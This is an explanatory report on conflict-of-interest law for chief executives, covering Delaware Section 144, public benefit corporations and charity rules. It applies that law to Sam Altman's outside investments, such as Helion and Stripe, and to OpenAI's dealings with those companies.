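# Conflicts of interest when the chief executive of a frontier AI company holds large outside investments

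## What is a conflict of interest, and what does the law ask of a chief executive who has one?

A person has a conflict of interest when a private interest could influence a decision they make on someone else's behalf. For a chief executive, the private interest is often an outside holding, a stake in another company that the executive owns personally or through a family fund. If the two companies do business with each other, the executive has an interest on both sides of the deal, which lawyers and accountants call a related-party transaction.

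Chief executives of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models, have many occasions for such conflicts because their companies buy chips, electricity, data and software on a very large scale and invest in start-ups. The best-documented case is Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to evidence shown in court in May 2026, he had holdings worth more than $2 billion in companies that had dealt with OpenAI. The law on such conflicts is far older than the AI industry. For OpenAI, most of it comes from Delaware, the state that charters the company, and some from charity law, because a charity controls OpenAI.

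### A simple example

Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a supplier that bids $100 million to sell equipment to her company. The supplier would make a $20 million profit on the contract. A rival offers equipment of the same quality for $90 million. If the supplier wins, her share of its profit is $2 million, while her company pays $10 million more than it had to.

Ethics codes commonly sort conflicts into actual, potential and apparent ones. The chief executive's conflict becomes actual when the bid arrives, because a decision she must make in the company's interest now affects her own money. It was only potential in the years before the bid, when she held the stake but the two firms had no dealings. If she had sold her shares last spring but the trade press still listed her as an investor, the conflict would be apparent, because outsiders would have reason to doubt her judgment even though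 she had nothing to gain.

A chief executive can have a conflict of interest without committing misconduct. The conflict exists whether or not it changes her decision, and a conflicted deal can be a good one. If the rival's machines break down every month, the $100 million bid might be the best on offer, and the company would hurt itself by refusing it because of her stake. She would commit misconduct if, for example, she hid the stake, steered the contract to the supplier or told the supplier what the rival had bid.

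### The duty of loyalty

Directors owe their company a duty of loyalty, and Delaware's courts hold officers, including chief executives, to the same duty. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide to its company law, a director may not put a personal motive ahead of the interests of the company and its stockholders. The guide's examples of breaches include having the company enter an unfair deal in which the director has an interest, and profiting from confidential company information. Our chief executive would breach the duty in the second way if she shared the rival's price.

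Loyalty matters so much in practice because it determines how closely a court will review a decision. Judges normally leave business decisions alone, even foolish ones, under a presumption called the business judgment rule. The presumption holds if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and they acted carefully and in good faith. If a majority had a conflict, the directors will generally have to prove that the deal was entirely fair to the company. They also risk their own money, because a Delaware charter may free directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

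The same duty covers business opportunities that an executive hears about before the company does. Suppose the chief executive bought her 10% of the supplier last year, after its founders pitched the investment to her over dinner. Under the corporate opportunity doctrine, she may have had to offer it to her company first. The Delaware Supreme Court set out the doctrine in *Guth v. Loft* (1939). The president of a candy and soda-fountain company had acquired the Pepsi-Cola business for himself with the help of the company's money and staff, and the court made him hand over the shares.

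When an executive personally takes a business opportunity, courts weigh whether the company could have afforded it, whether it was in the company's line of business, whether the company had an interest or a reasonable expectation in it, and whether taking it would conflict with the executive's duties. In *Broz v. Cellular Information Systems* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court said that an executive need not formally present every opportunity to the board, though doing so is the safest course.

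A company can also give up its claim to business opportunities in advance. Section 122(17) of the Delaware Code lets it renounce specific opportunities, or whole classes of them, in its charter or by a board decision. Charters are public, but board resolutions usually are not, so outsiders often cannot tell whether an executive who invests in a start-up close to the company's business has taken an opportunity that belonged to it or had its permission.

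### How a conflicted deal becomes safe in Delaware

In the nineteenth century, a conflict of interest was enough by itself to make a deal void or voidable, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 144*. Section 144 of Delaware's General Corporation Law ended that rule, and for decades it did little more. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) made the section's protection much stronger. If a deal meets the section's conditions, a court may not award damages or grant other relief against a director or officer because of the conflict.

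The amended section of the Delaware Code covers deals between a corporation and any business in which one of its directors or officers has a financial interest. It sets no minimum size for the interest, so the 10% stake is enough. The chief executive and her board can make the supplier's contract legally safe in any one of three ways.

**Approval by disinterested directors.** Every member of the board, or of a board committee, must know the material facts about the chief executive's stake and about the contract, including any part she played in starting or negotiating it. A majority of the disinterested directors must then vote for the contract, in good faith and without gross negligence. If the chief executive and two other directors on a seven-member board hold large stakes in the supplier, four disinterested directors remain, and three of them must vote yes. If a fourth member also had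 such a stake, most of the board would be conflicted, and the contract would need approval from a committee of at least two directors whom the board has found to be disinterested.

**Approval by disinterested stockholders.** The company can ask its stockholders to vote on the contract. The vote must be informed and uncoerced, and a majority of the votes cast by stockholders with no material interest in the contract must favor it.

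Without either approval, the contract still stands if it is fair to the corporation and its stockholders. Courts look at the price and how the parties reached it. Our chief executive would struggle to show that the contract was fair, because there was a $90 million bid for equal equipment.

A director is not disinterested if she is a party to the deal, has a material interest in it, or has a material relationship (familial, financial, professional or other) with someone who has such an interest. The code gives no dollar figure for materiality. An interest or relationship is material if it would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. A director might fail this test if she owes her career to the chief executive, but pass if they only play golf together.

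Under Section 144, a chief executive with a conflict can attend the meeting, take part in the negotiation and even vote without removing the deal's legal protection, provided that the directors know the facts and enough disinterested directors approve. Recusal, which means withdrawing from a decision and in stricter forms from discussing, preparing or proposing it, is therefore largely a matter of company policy and good sense. The section does not prevent a stockholder from asking a court to intervene because a deal broke the company's charter or its agreement with a government authority, or from suing outsiders who knowingly helped a director breach a duty.

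### What the courts have made of the new law

On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld both the bar on damages and the law's retroactive reach in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, as described in Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026). The amendments took effect on March 25, 2025, but they also cover earlier deals and exempt only lawsuits already pending on February 17, 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025).

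*Ayers v. Foley*, decided in June 2026, made it harder to challenge directors' independence, but only at companies with stock listed on a national exchange. If such a company's board has found a director independent under the exchange's rules, a plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise. Bouchard, Darby and Lu report in *Delaware’s First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor* that shared board seats and joint minority investments in sports teams were not enough. Directors of a privately held AI company don't get this added presumption of independence, so their ties to the chief executive remain easier to challenge.

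In *Dodiya v. Franklin*, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) found a limit to the protection. According to the complaint, the chief executive of the sweetener maker Whole Earth Brands secretly sent his father's investment firm a report that valued the company at $9.73 a share when the stock traded at $3.84. His father's investment vehicle later bid $4.00. The chief executive recused himself but refused to sign a promise to avoid confidential information about the sale. He then went on leave and resigned as chief executive, but kept his board seat. The board later sent him papers on the sale process and let him attend an update on the bid. The company told stockholders in its proxy statement that he had received no such information, and they eventually approved a price of $4.875.

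At this stage the court must accept those facts as true, though nobody has yet proved them, and on those facts neither the directors' approval nor the stockholders' vote protected the deal. The judge described a "striking breakdown in corporate governance," but, as Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* explains, the court dismissed the claims against the five outside directors because the company's charter shielded them from damages for carelessness. Claims went forward against the chief executive and the executive chairman, who had obtained a $1.4 million consulting agreement on the day the board approved the merger. A deal can therefore lose its protection when the company does not enforce a recusal, even though the directors who failed to enforce it may owe no damages.

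### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI's operating company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' interests. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* also requires them to weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Directors have a lot of discretion in balancing these interests. For example, a board could choose a more expensive supplier because its factory pollutes less, and a court would accept the decision so long as the directors were informed, had no personal stake in it, and a sensible person could approve it.

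*Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes *Drakes Landing*, a July 2026 case that produced the first written Delaware decision on what directors of public benefit corporations owe in a sale of control. A committee of outside directors at a student lender short of cash had approved a financing that let two existing lenders raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. The plaintiffs conceded that the committee was disinterested, and the court dismissed the case. Our chief executive is not disinterested in the supplier's bid, so she could not claim the same protection for her vote on it, whatever public purpose she cited.

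Stockholders of an unlisted public benefit corporation can sue over the balancing itself only if they together own at least 2% of its shares, and members of the public cannot sue over it. The 2% rule does not apply to an ordinary loyalty suit over a conflicted contract.

### When a charity is in control

A charity has no owners to vote on a deal or object to its price, so the law relies on tax authorities and attorneys general to oversee such deals. Federal tax law bars a tax-exempt charity from letting its earnings go to insiders, and allows other private parties to benefit only incidentally from its charitable work. For a long time the main penalty was loss of the exemption, which punished the charity for the insider's conduct.

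Section 4958 of the Internal Revenue Code, added by Congress in 1996, taxes the insider instead. If a public charity gives someone with substantial influence over it more than it gets in return, that person owes a tax of 25% of the excess, and another 200% if he or she does not undo the deal in time. Managers who knowingly approved the deal can also owe a tax. If a charity overpaid by $10 million for the equipment in our example, and the seller was a firm wholly owned by the charity's chief executive, the chief executive would owe $2.5 million, plus $20 million if the deal was not undone in time.

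This tax is hard to apply to minority stakes. A company counts as an insider in its own right only if insiders and their families hold more than 35% of its voting power. A supplier in which the chief executive holds 10% falls well below that threshold, so the tax authorities would have to show that the benefit reached her indirectly. Private foundations, which are typically funded by one donor, face a separate, stricter rule that bans most dealings with insiders, even at a fair price.

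California's rule for charities, section 5233 of its Corporations Code, covers any deal in which a director has a material financial interest. Delaware company law accepts either approval or fairness, but California generally requires both, along with other conditions. The charity must have entered the deal for its own benefit, on fair and reasonable terms, after a vote that excludes the interested director, and its board must have looked into whether it could reasonably have got a better arrangement. The supplier's $100 million bid would fail this test even if every disinterested director had voted for it, because there was a better bid. Alternatively, the attorney general can approve the deal before or after it closes, as can a court in a case to which the attorney general is a party.

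### Which rules apply to OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since a reorganization announced on October 28, 2025, the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation, and it controls a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. At closing, the Foundation held 26% of the Group's stock, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation's control comes from special rights to appoint and remove the Group's directors, not from the size of its stake. When the reorganization closed, every Foundation director, including Altman, also sat on the Group's board, except Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety and security committee, who attended as a non-voting observer. A second Foundation director was to leave the Group's board within a year.

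When OpenAI Group buys from a company in which Altman has a stake, section 144 and the rules for public benefit corporations govern the deal. The duties that applied to older deals are harder to determine. Before the reorganization, the for-profit arm was a limited partnership and later a limited-liability company. Delaware lets the owners of both kinds of business reduce fiduciary duties by contract, so the executives' duties depended heavily on private agreements.

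Charity law governs the Foundation's own grants and purchases and how its directors use their power over the Group. The federal tax on excess benefits can reach benefits that pass through a company the charity controls, though a charity with 26% of the stock and the power to choose the whole board is an unusual case for that rule. Section 5233 probably does not apply directly, because it covers charities formed under California law and the Foundation is a Delaware corporation. California's attorney general still supervises charitable assets held in the state, and OpenAI negotiated its reorganization with the attorneys general of both states for nearly a year.

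### Where the chief executive's wealth lies

The chief executive choosing between the two bids might also own shares in the company she runs. Choosing the supplier she has invested in earns her $2 million and costs the company $10 million. If she owns 1% of the company, her share of that loss is $100,000, and she still gains $1.9 million overall. She would need to own 20% for the loss to cancel the gain, and with 30% she would be $1 million worse off. A chief executive whose wealth is mostly stock in their own company therefore has a financial reason to refuse a bad deal with a firm in which they hold a small stake.

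A chief executive also faces temptations over his pay, the price of a takeover, or a safety measure that would delay a profitable product. Delaware law mostly does not treat the decision about a safety measure as a conflict. Under section 365, owning stock in a public benefit corporation does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when he balances profit against the public purpose. Someone concerned mainly with the mission might even prefer a chief executive with no shares in the company.

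Altman was reportedly not taking equity in the reorganized company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. A chief executive without equity loses nothing directly when the company overpays, and he stands to gain if he owns part of the seller. Disclosure and a disinterested vote can address this conflict for each contract. They work less well when he holds a stake in a business that gains value whenever the AI industry grows, such as an energy company. This is because section 144 applies to an "act or transaction", and a decision to expand faster may involve no transaction with the energy company.

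## What does Sam Altman own outside OpenAI, and how did he come to own it?

Most of what the public knows about Altman's outside holdings comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival AI developer, sued Altman and OpenAI for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, among other claims. On May 12, 2026, while Altman testified in Oakland, California, Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI. The list included the fair market value of his holdings on December 31, 2025. Altman rejects Musk's claims and testified that he had recused himself from key discussions with companies in which he had invested.

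The table below follows the account in The Indian Express, which draws on Reuters reporting and gives values for four of the holdings.

| Company | Business | Altman's holding on December 31, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Fusion power | $1.7 billion |
| Stripe | Financial software | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-aging drugs | $258 million |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million |
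| Reddit | Social media | Already sold |
| Degree (known as Lattice) | Software for managing employees | – |
| Humane | AI devices | – |
| Software Applications | AI software | – |
| Trialspark (now Formation Bio) | Drug development with AI | – |

The four values add up to about $2.6 billion. The Helion stake accounts for almost two-thirds of that, and the Cerebras stake for about 0.1%. Altman confirmed under cross-examination that he owns roughly a third of Helion, according to GeekWire, which followed the hearing over the court's audio feed.

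Helion's value is also the hardest to estimate. The company has no revenue and no stock exchange lists its shares, so its value depends on what investors pay when it raises money. A funding round announced in January 2025 valued Helion at $5.4 billion, which would make a stake of just under a third worth about $1.7 billion. The figure on the exhibit therefore appears to be based on a price that was almost a year old, and Altman might not have been able to sell his shares for that much on the last day of 2025.

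### Gains since the end of 2025

Two days after the hearing, Cerebras went public at $185 a share. Altman held 89,373 shares, according to court documents cited by Oninvest. Trading opened at $350, which made his stake worth about $30 million by Business Insider's calculation. The price slipped during the day, but *Cerebras CEO Is Worth $3.2 Billion After Year’s Largest IPO* (Bloomberg, 2026) still put the first-day rise at about 68%. Newcomer valued Altman's stake at roughly $27.6 million at the close. That is more than eight times the value on the exhibit, but the $24 million gain adds only about 1% to the holdings listed there.

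Helion's rise in value matters far more. In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, in an article carried by Mint, that Helion planned to raise $250 million at a $15 billion valuation in a round led by Thrive Capital, a large investor in OpenAI. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a Chinese article openly hostile to Altman that relays the Journal's reporting from June, gives a valuation of $15.5 billion after Thrive invested and puts Altman's stake at at least $4.1 billion. The article's tone is a reason for caution, but its valuation is close to the one Helion was reportedly seeking two months earlier.

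If the June figure is right, Altman's Helion shares gained at least $2.4 billion on paper in six months, about a hundred times what his stake in Cerebras gained between the end of 2025 and the close of the company's first day of trading. The Helion shares alone would be worth more than Forbes's estimate of his entire fortune, which The Indian Express reported in May as $4 billion.

### What the exhibit leaves out

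The exhibit covers only companies that had dealt with OpenAI, which leaves out most of Altman's investments. Quartz reported that the Journal found in 2024 that he had invested in hundreds of start-ups and that his holdings were worth at least $2.8 billion. Subtracting the exhibit's total from that figure would not give the value of his other investments, because Altman sold his Reddit shares and Helion's value changed between the two dates.

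Some of the missing companies work in fields that matter to OpenAI. According to Wallstreetcn's account of the June reporting, the Journal identified more than 80 companies in Altman's portfolio that work in computing, energy or biomedicine, and at least ten companies in which he had invested heavily had reached agreements with OpenAI or were negotiating them. Stoke Space, a rocket maker that does not appear on the exhibit, held talks with OpenAI. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that Altman had an interest in Stoke Space through his family office.

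A list of holdings gives an incomplete picture of Altman's interests. He co-founded Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyes, in 2019 (Fortune, 2023). In 2025 he helped start Merge Labs, which develops brain-computer interfaces, and OpenAI said in January 2026 that it was investing in the company. Neither venture appears in the exhibit. Altman sits on Merge's board, but his spokesperson told the Journal that he owns no equity in it. A founder and director can have a reputation at stake in a company without owning equity, and a director owes a duty of loyalty to each company on whose board he sits.

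### How a startup accelerator produces such a portfolio

Altman was president of Y Combinator, the best-known startup accelerator, from 2014 to 2019. An accelerator gives young companies a little money, training and contacts in return for a small share of each. For most of Altman's presidency, Y Combinator's standard offer was $120,000 for 7% of a company, valuing the whole company at about $1.7 million. Those shares went to Y Combinator's own funds. Altman built his personal portfolio by investing separately, and according to the Journal's article in Mint, he used his position to invest on a scale that rivaled large venture firms.

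Someone in Altman's position can become very rich from small investments. As a simplified example, suppose a partner at an accelerator puts $50,000 of her own money into a start-up valued at $5 million, which gives her 1%. As the start-up grows, it sells new shares to other investors, and her share falls to 0.5%. If the company is eventually worth $1 billion, her stake is worth $5 million. That is enough to cover a hundred investments of this size, even if she loses everything on the other 99. It therefore makes sense for her to invest in many companies, as long as she has a good chance of including one or two of the big successes.

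An accelerator improves that chance because its partners meet founders before most investors have heard of them and can watch them work for months. Altman's job gave him access to a stream of young founders who wanted his advice and his money, according to a Fortune article on his Reddit shares. The same article lists Airbnb, Uber and Stripe among his most successful investments. The $633 million Stripe stake on the exhibit probably represents no more than about 1% of the company, which was worth $65 billion in 2024, according to Quartz.

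Altman and Reddit's founders were in Y Combinator's first class in 2005, where he was working on his own start-up, Loopt. In 2014 he led a $50 million funding round for Reddit and joined its board, where he stayed for seven years. He invested $50 million in 2021 and another $10 million later that year. When Reddit went public in March 2024, he held more shares than its chief executive. By October 30, 2024, his 12.2 million shares were worth about $1.4 billion. According to the exhibit, he had sold his stake by the end of 2025.

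Altman's stake in Helion also came through personal contacts. He testified that he was friends with its founders and first invested in 2015, though the Journal dates his first stake to 2014. GeekWire reported that he recruited the company into Y Combinator and became chairman of Helion's board shortly afterward, in 2015. He remained on the board until March 2026.

Investing alongside one's employer itself creates a conflict of interest. The partner in the example is supposed to help every company in the program, but she gains most when the ones she has backed do well. She might also take a place in a funding round that the accelerator's fund would have wanted. In November 2023 the Washington Post reported that Altman's personal investments in start-ups he found through Y Combinator had caused concern there. It also reported that others at the firm had made such investments, and that the firm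 later limited the practice.

The Post reported that Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder and Altman's mentor, had asked Altman to leave, and described a pattern of clashes that some people attributed to a self-serving approach. Graham has disputed that the firm fired Altman. In May 2024 he wrote that Y Combinator had asked Altman to choose between running it and running OpenAI, and had not wanted him to leave.

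### The large investments came later

Altman first came to own parts of so many companies through Y Combinator, but he made his largest investments in Helion and Retro, which dominate the exhibit, after he became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. In 2021 he put $375 million into Helion, three-quarters of a $500 million round and his largest single investment up to that point. He also invested $180 million in Retro. According to Fortune (2024), he told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that the two investments had taken basically all of his liquid net worth.

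Those two companies account for about three-quarters of the value published from the exhibit, and they are very different investments from Altman's small stakes in several hundred start-ups. OpenAI buys software, data and equipment from many suppliers, so anyone who owns part of that many technology companies will eventually find some of them doing business with it. Nine overlaps are therefore weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI favored his companies. But they are little help in judging Helion, where he owned a third of the company, was chairman and had invested a large part of his fortune. According to the Journal, he has said that Helion is the only pursuit besides OpenAI that takes much of his time.

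### Hydrazine

Altman has held many of his investments through funds. One, Hydrazine, began as a venture capital firm. The New Yorker reported in 2016 that he had started it with $21 million, including money from the investor Peter Thiel, and had put three-quarters of that into Y Combinator companies. The Journal now describes Hydrazine as a family office, a private firm that manages the investments of one wealthy person or family. Altman's husband invested in Stoke Space through Hydrazine, according to a person familiar with the matter.

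A family office can make a conflict harder for outsiders to see. A start-up's shareholder records may name a fund but not the people who benefit from it, and someone other than the executive may have made the investment. A company that asks its chief executive only about shares in his own name would miss both kinds of holding. Hydrazine can also create financial ties between colleagues. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, disclosed in court on May 4, 2026, that he owns a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses $38 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*.

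### Borrowing against start-up shares

Altman has pledged start-up shares as collateral for a line of credit from JPMorgan and uses the money to invest in other companies, according to the Journal's article in Mint. Wealthy people often borrow this way, which lets them raise cash while keeping shares they expect to rise, without owing the capital gains tax a sale would bring. But the loan gives the borrower a stronger reason to want his companies' valuations to go up.

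As an invented example, suppose an investor has private shares worth $1 billion and his bank will lend him up to 20% of their value. He borrows the full $200 million and invests it in more start-ups. If the next funding rounds double the value of the original shares, he can borrow another $200 million without selling anything. If they halve it, the bank will lend only $100 million against those shares, so he must repay the other $100 million or pledge other assets as collateral.

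He would struggle to raise that $100 million by selling private shares. There are few buyers, the company often has to approve the sale, and anyone who knows he needs cash will offer a low price. A sale at a low price can also lead other investors to mark down the shares he still has. An investor without debt could wait for a better year.

The borrower also has to pay interest, and start-ups rarely pay dividends that could cover it. At 6%, interest on $200 million comes to $12 million a year. Altman's 2024 salary from OpenAI was $66,000, which would cover about two days of that interest. Someone in this position needs to sell shares occasionally or keep borrowing, and both are easier when valuations are rising.

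A small group of new investors often sets those valuations. When one of them buys a few percent of a start-up at a higher price, everyone else's shares are worth more on paper. A contract with a famous customer can help persuade an investor to pay that price, so an agreement with OpenAI can increase the value of Altman's holdings long before the start-up earns any money from it.

How much the credit line affects Altman's choices depends on how much he owes and which assets secure the debt. If he has borrowed heavily against Helion shares, a failed funding round there could force him to find cash quickly. But he may also have plenty of cash available. His Reddit stake was worth more than a billion dollars in late 2024, and depending on when he sold, the proceeds could have repaid a large loan. The credit line doesn't prove that he is under financial pressure, but it is a reason to ask OpenAI's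 board whether it knows the terms.

### Why he owns no OpenAI stock

Altman has a large outside portfolio but no direct equity in OpenAI. His salary was $66,000 in 2024, the latest year with public data when the Journal's article appeared in Mint in April 2026. By contrast, the founders of large technology companies usually have most of their wealth in the companies they run. The boards of public companies also tend to pay their chief executives in stock and bar them from taking significant stakes in outside ventures, as the article pointed out.

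Altman's lack of equity in OpenAI dates from its years as a nonprofit. In a 2024 interview on the *All-In* podcast, he said he had gone without equity because OpenAI's board needed a majority of disinterested directors, which in this case meant directors without equity in the company. He has also cited his motivation for the work, telling a Senate hearing in 2023, "I'm doing this because I love it."

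Reuters reported in September 2024 that OpenAI's planned restructuring would give Altman equity in the company for the first time. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, said at the time that the directors had discussed whether giving Altman equity would help the company and its mission, but had not discussed specific figures or made a decision. The reorganization OpenAI completed in October 2025 reportedly gave him no equity.

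In an interview that Vanity Fair recorded on September 11, 2026, and published on October 5, Altman said he wished he had just taken stock in OpenAI (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). He confirmed that he has no direct equity, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old Y Combinator investment. He called his choice a mistake and said that having no equity had become a "big trust-destroying thing" because most people don't think about the world that way. He also said that he used to be very motivated by money but that there is no more "stuff" he wants.

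OpenAI expected a valuation of around $850 billion in its planned stock offering, according to the April article in Mint. If OpenAI granted Altman 1% of its stock, the grant would be worth $8.5 billion at that price, about twice the reported value of his Helion stake in June. He would then lose a great deal from any decision that badly damaged OpenAI. But like the chief executive with 1% of her company in the earlier example, he could still profit from a bad contract. For every $100 million that OpenAI overpaid Helion, he would lose $1 million and, if he still owned a third of Helion, gain about $33 million.

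## What happened when OpenAI dealt with companies Altman had invested in?

OpenAI pays Stripe, in which Altman owns about 1%, to process its customers' payments. OpenAI staff have also reviewed a proposal to invest $500 million in Helion, in which he owned almost a third. Well before the trial, *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich* (Jin, Dotan and Hagey, 2024) reported that many companies he had backed did business with OpenAI. Whether a deal is concerning depends on the size of his stake, his role in the deal and how good a reason OpenAI had to make it.

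Altman's general answer in court was that he was recused from related-party transactions and let the companies' boards decide, according to Lopatto's (2026) live coverage for The Verge. The Mendocino Voice reported that he also described his conflicts as fully disclosed. His answers about individual deals were more specific and show that his role in them varied considerably.

### Helion and the 2024 energy agreement

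By late 2022, Altman had chaired Helion's board for about seven years, and he had invested $375 million in the company in 2021. According to The Indian Express, he testified that he then asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal.

OpenAI had an obvious use for the electricity. GeekWire reported that Altman acknowledged spending "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI on securing energy and computing power. He did this work while also chairing Helion. Other technology companies have signed fusion contracts too. Microsoft agreed in 2023 to buy 50 megawatts from Helion, and Google has a deal for 200 megawatts with a rival, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Nobody has yet shown that fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, can produce electricity commercially. But a buyer that pays only for the power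 it receives risks little by signing early and may get a better price.

Helion and OpenAI signed their first agreement in 2024. Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. He said that OpenAI has never bought or received any power from Helion, and that the agreement gave it the opportunity to do so later. Wallstreetcn, relaying the Journal's reporting from June 2026, calls the agreement non-binding. The same article reports that Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who has children with Musk, testified that fusion was a speculative technology.

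If the agreement was non-binding, it could hardly have cost OpenAI much, even if Zilis is right about fusion. Helion benefited immediately, because it could tell investors that the maker of ChatGPT wanted its electricity.

### The proposal to invest $500 million

Helion needed new investors after its technology fell behind schedule. It had said its seventh prototype, Polaris, was on track to meet a 2024 target of producing more electricity than it consumed. The company missed that target and later began to run short of cash, according to the Journal's April 2026 article in Mint. Helion said Polaris had reached technical milestones that strengthened its confidence. The company guards its technology closely and does not publish its research, so outside experts have trouble judging its progress.

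The Journal reported that Altman asked OpenAI to lead Helion's next funding round. Helion expected to raise up to $1 billion at a valuation of about $35 billion, more than six times its January 2025 valuation of $5.4 billion. OpenAI would provide roughly $500 million. People familiar with the request told the Journal that it unnerved some of the OpenAI employees who heard about it, and that staff who considered it doubted whether Helion's technology would work. Some employees stayed out of a Slack channel about the investment because they feared their messages might end up in court.

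OpenAI refused to invest. The account of what happened before the refusal comes from the Journal's unnamed sources. The House Oversight Committee (2026) repeated it in a May 8 letter to Altman, but its footnotes cite the Journal, so the letter adds no independent evidence. A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal between OpenAI and Helion.

Altman may have both made the proposal and recused himself. When Molo asked what his recusal meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms." Someone who recuses himself only from those two steps can still suggest a deal and argue for it. Whether or not so narrow a recusal is adequate, employees who reviewed the plan would have known that their chief executive wanted it.

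### What Altman stood to gain

The exhibit lists Altman's Helion shares at $1.7 billion, which implies a stake of about 31% at the company's $5.4 billion valuation. The table shows what that stake would be worth at each valuation in the record, assuming no new shares reduced his percentage.

| Funding round | Helion's valuation | Altman's stake at about 31% |
|---|---|---|
| Completed in January 2025 | $5.4 billion | $1.7 billion |
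| Proposed to OpenAI | $35 billion | $11 billion |
| Planned in April 2026 | $15 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Completed in June 2026 | $15.5 billion | $4.9 billion |

At the proposed price, OpenAI's $500 million would have bought about 1.4% of Helion, and the value of Altman's shares would have risen by about $9.3 billion on paper, or almost $19 for every dollar OpenAI invested. He could not have sold all his shares at that price, but a higher valuation would have been useful to him even without a sale, since he borrows against his start-up shares.

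OpenAI had a possible reason to want part of Helion. If it planned to sign a very large power contract, the contract would make Helion more valuable, and owning shares would let OpenAI keep some of that gain. That would be a reason to buy at a low price or to ask for shares in return for its business, whereas Altman, who already owned shares, stood to benefit more from a high price.

The later round gives a rough idea of how expensive the proposal was. At Helion's June valuation, $500 million would have bought 3.2% of the company, more than twice the share it would have bought at $35 billion. If OpenAI had bought at the higher valuation and then marked its shares down to the June price, it would have lost about $280 million on paper. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Altman, because Helion might have been worth more with $1 billion in new cash and OpenAI as its lead investor, and OpenAI's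 refusal may have made other investors more cautious.

All the figures for Altman's stake in Helion are approximate, partly because each sale of new shares dilutes the existing owners. New money made up 3% of Helion's valuation in the June round, so if Altman bought nothing, his stake would have shrunk from 31.5% to about 30.5%, worth $4.7 billion. The Journal's figure, as reported by Wallstreetcn, is at least $4.1 billion, or about 26% of the company, which is lower than the June sale alone can explain.

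Share classes and warrants might affect the value of Altman's stake in Helion. A start-up's headline valuation usually applies the price of the newest shares to all the others, but the newest shares often carry a right to be paid first if the company is sold, and older shares without that right are worth less. Warrants, which let their owners buy shares at a fixed price, can also reduce everyone else's percentage. Outsiders can't tell whether Altman's stake is worth closer to $4 billion or $5 billion without Helion's full list of shareholders and the terms of each share class. Either figure is much less than the $11 billion implied by the proposal.

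### The right to buy 50 gigawatts

OpenAI turned down the shares but still negotiated to buy electricity from Helion. On March 23, 2026, Axios reported that the companies were in advanced talks, citing one person familiar with the situation. Under the terms being discussed, OpenAI would get a guaranteed share of Helion's output, initially 12.5%, amounting to the equivalent of 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. The talks concerned a basic framework, and many conditions were still undecided, including where Helion would build. OpenAI declined to comment. In April the Journal reported that the two companies had reached a deal that gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035.

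Altman left Helion's board in March, as OpenAI and Helion began to explore working together on a large scale. He wrote on X that it was difficult for him to be on both boards. According to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board*, he added that he would keep a financial interest in Helion and "still be recused from negotiations." Axios's source also said he had recused himself from the talks. He had left the board of Oklo, another nuclear start-up, a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion*. Leaving Helion's board ended his duty of loyalty to the company as a director, but he still had the same financial reason to want it to do well.

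Altman said in court that he knew about a second agreement with Helion in March 2026 but did not know its details. If that is true, he was less involved in this agreement than in the investment proposal.

The quantities are very large for a company that has never sold any electricity and is still building its first plant, in Malaga, Washington. Helion has said each of its reactors will generate 50 megawatts, so it would need 100 to supply OpenAI with 5 gigawatts and 1,000 to supply 50. BusinessGhana's *Helion in talks with OpenAi* gives much higher numbers, 800 reactors by 2030 and another 7,200 by 2035, because it assumes that OpenAI would keep buying 12.5% of Helion's output. On that assumption, Helion's total output in 2035 would be 400 gigawatts, not far below the average electricity use of the United States.

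OpenAI could want the contract even if it doubts this schedule, because a right to buy power is an option it can ignore if the power never arrives or costs too much. If Helion succeeds, OpenAI would have a claim on a large supply of electricity that its competitors would also want. The value of that claim depends on the price formula and on anything OpenAI has to pay in advance. A contract with no advance payment would be a sensible bet for any company that expects to need so much power, whoever owned the supplier.

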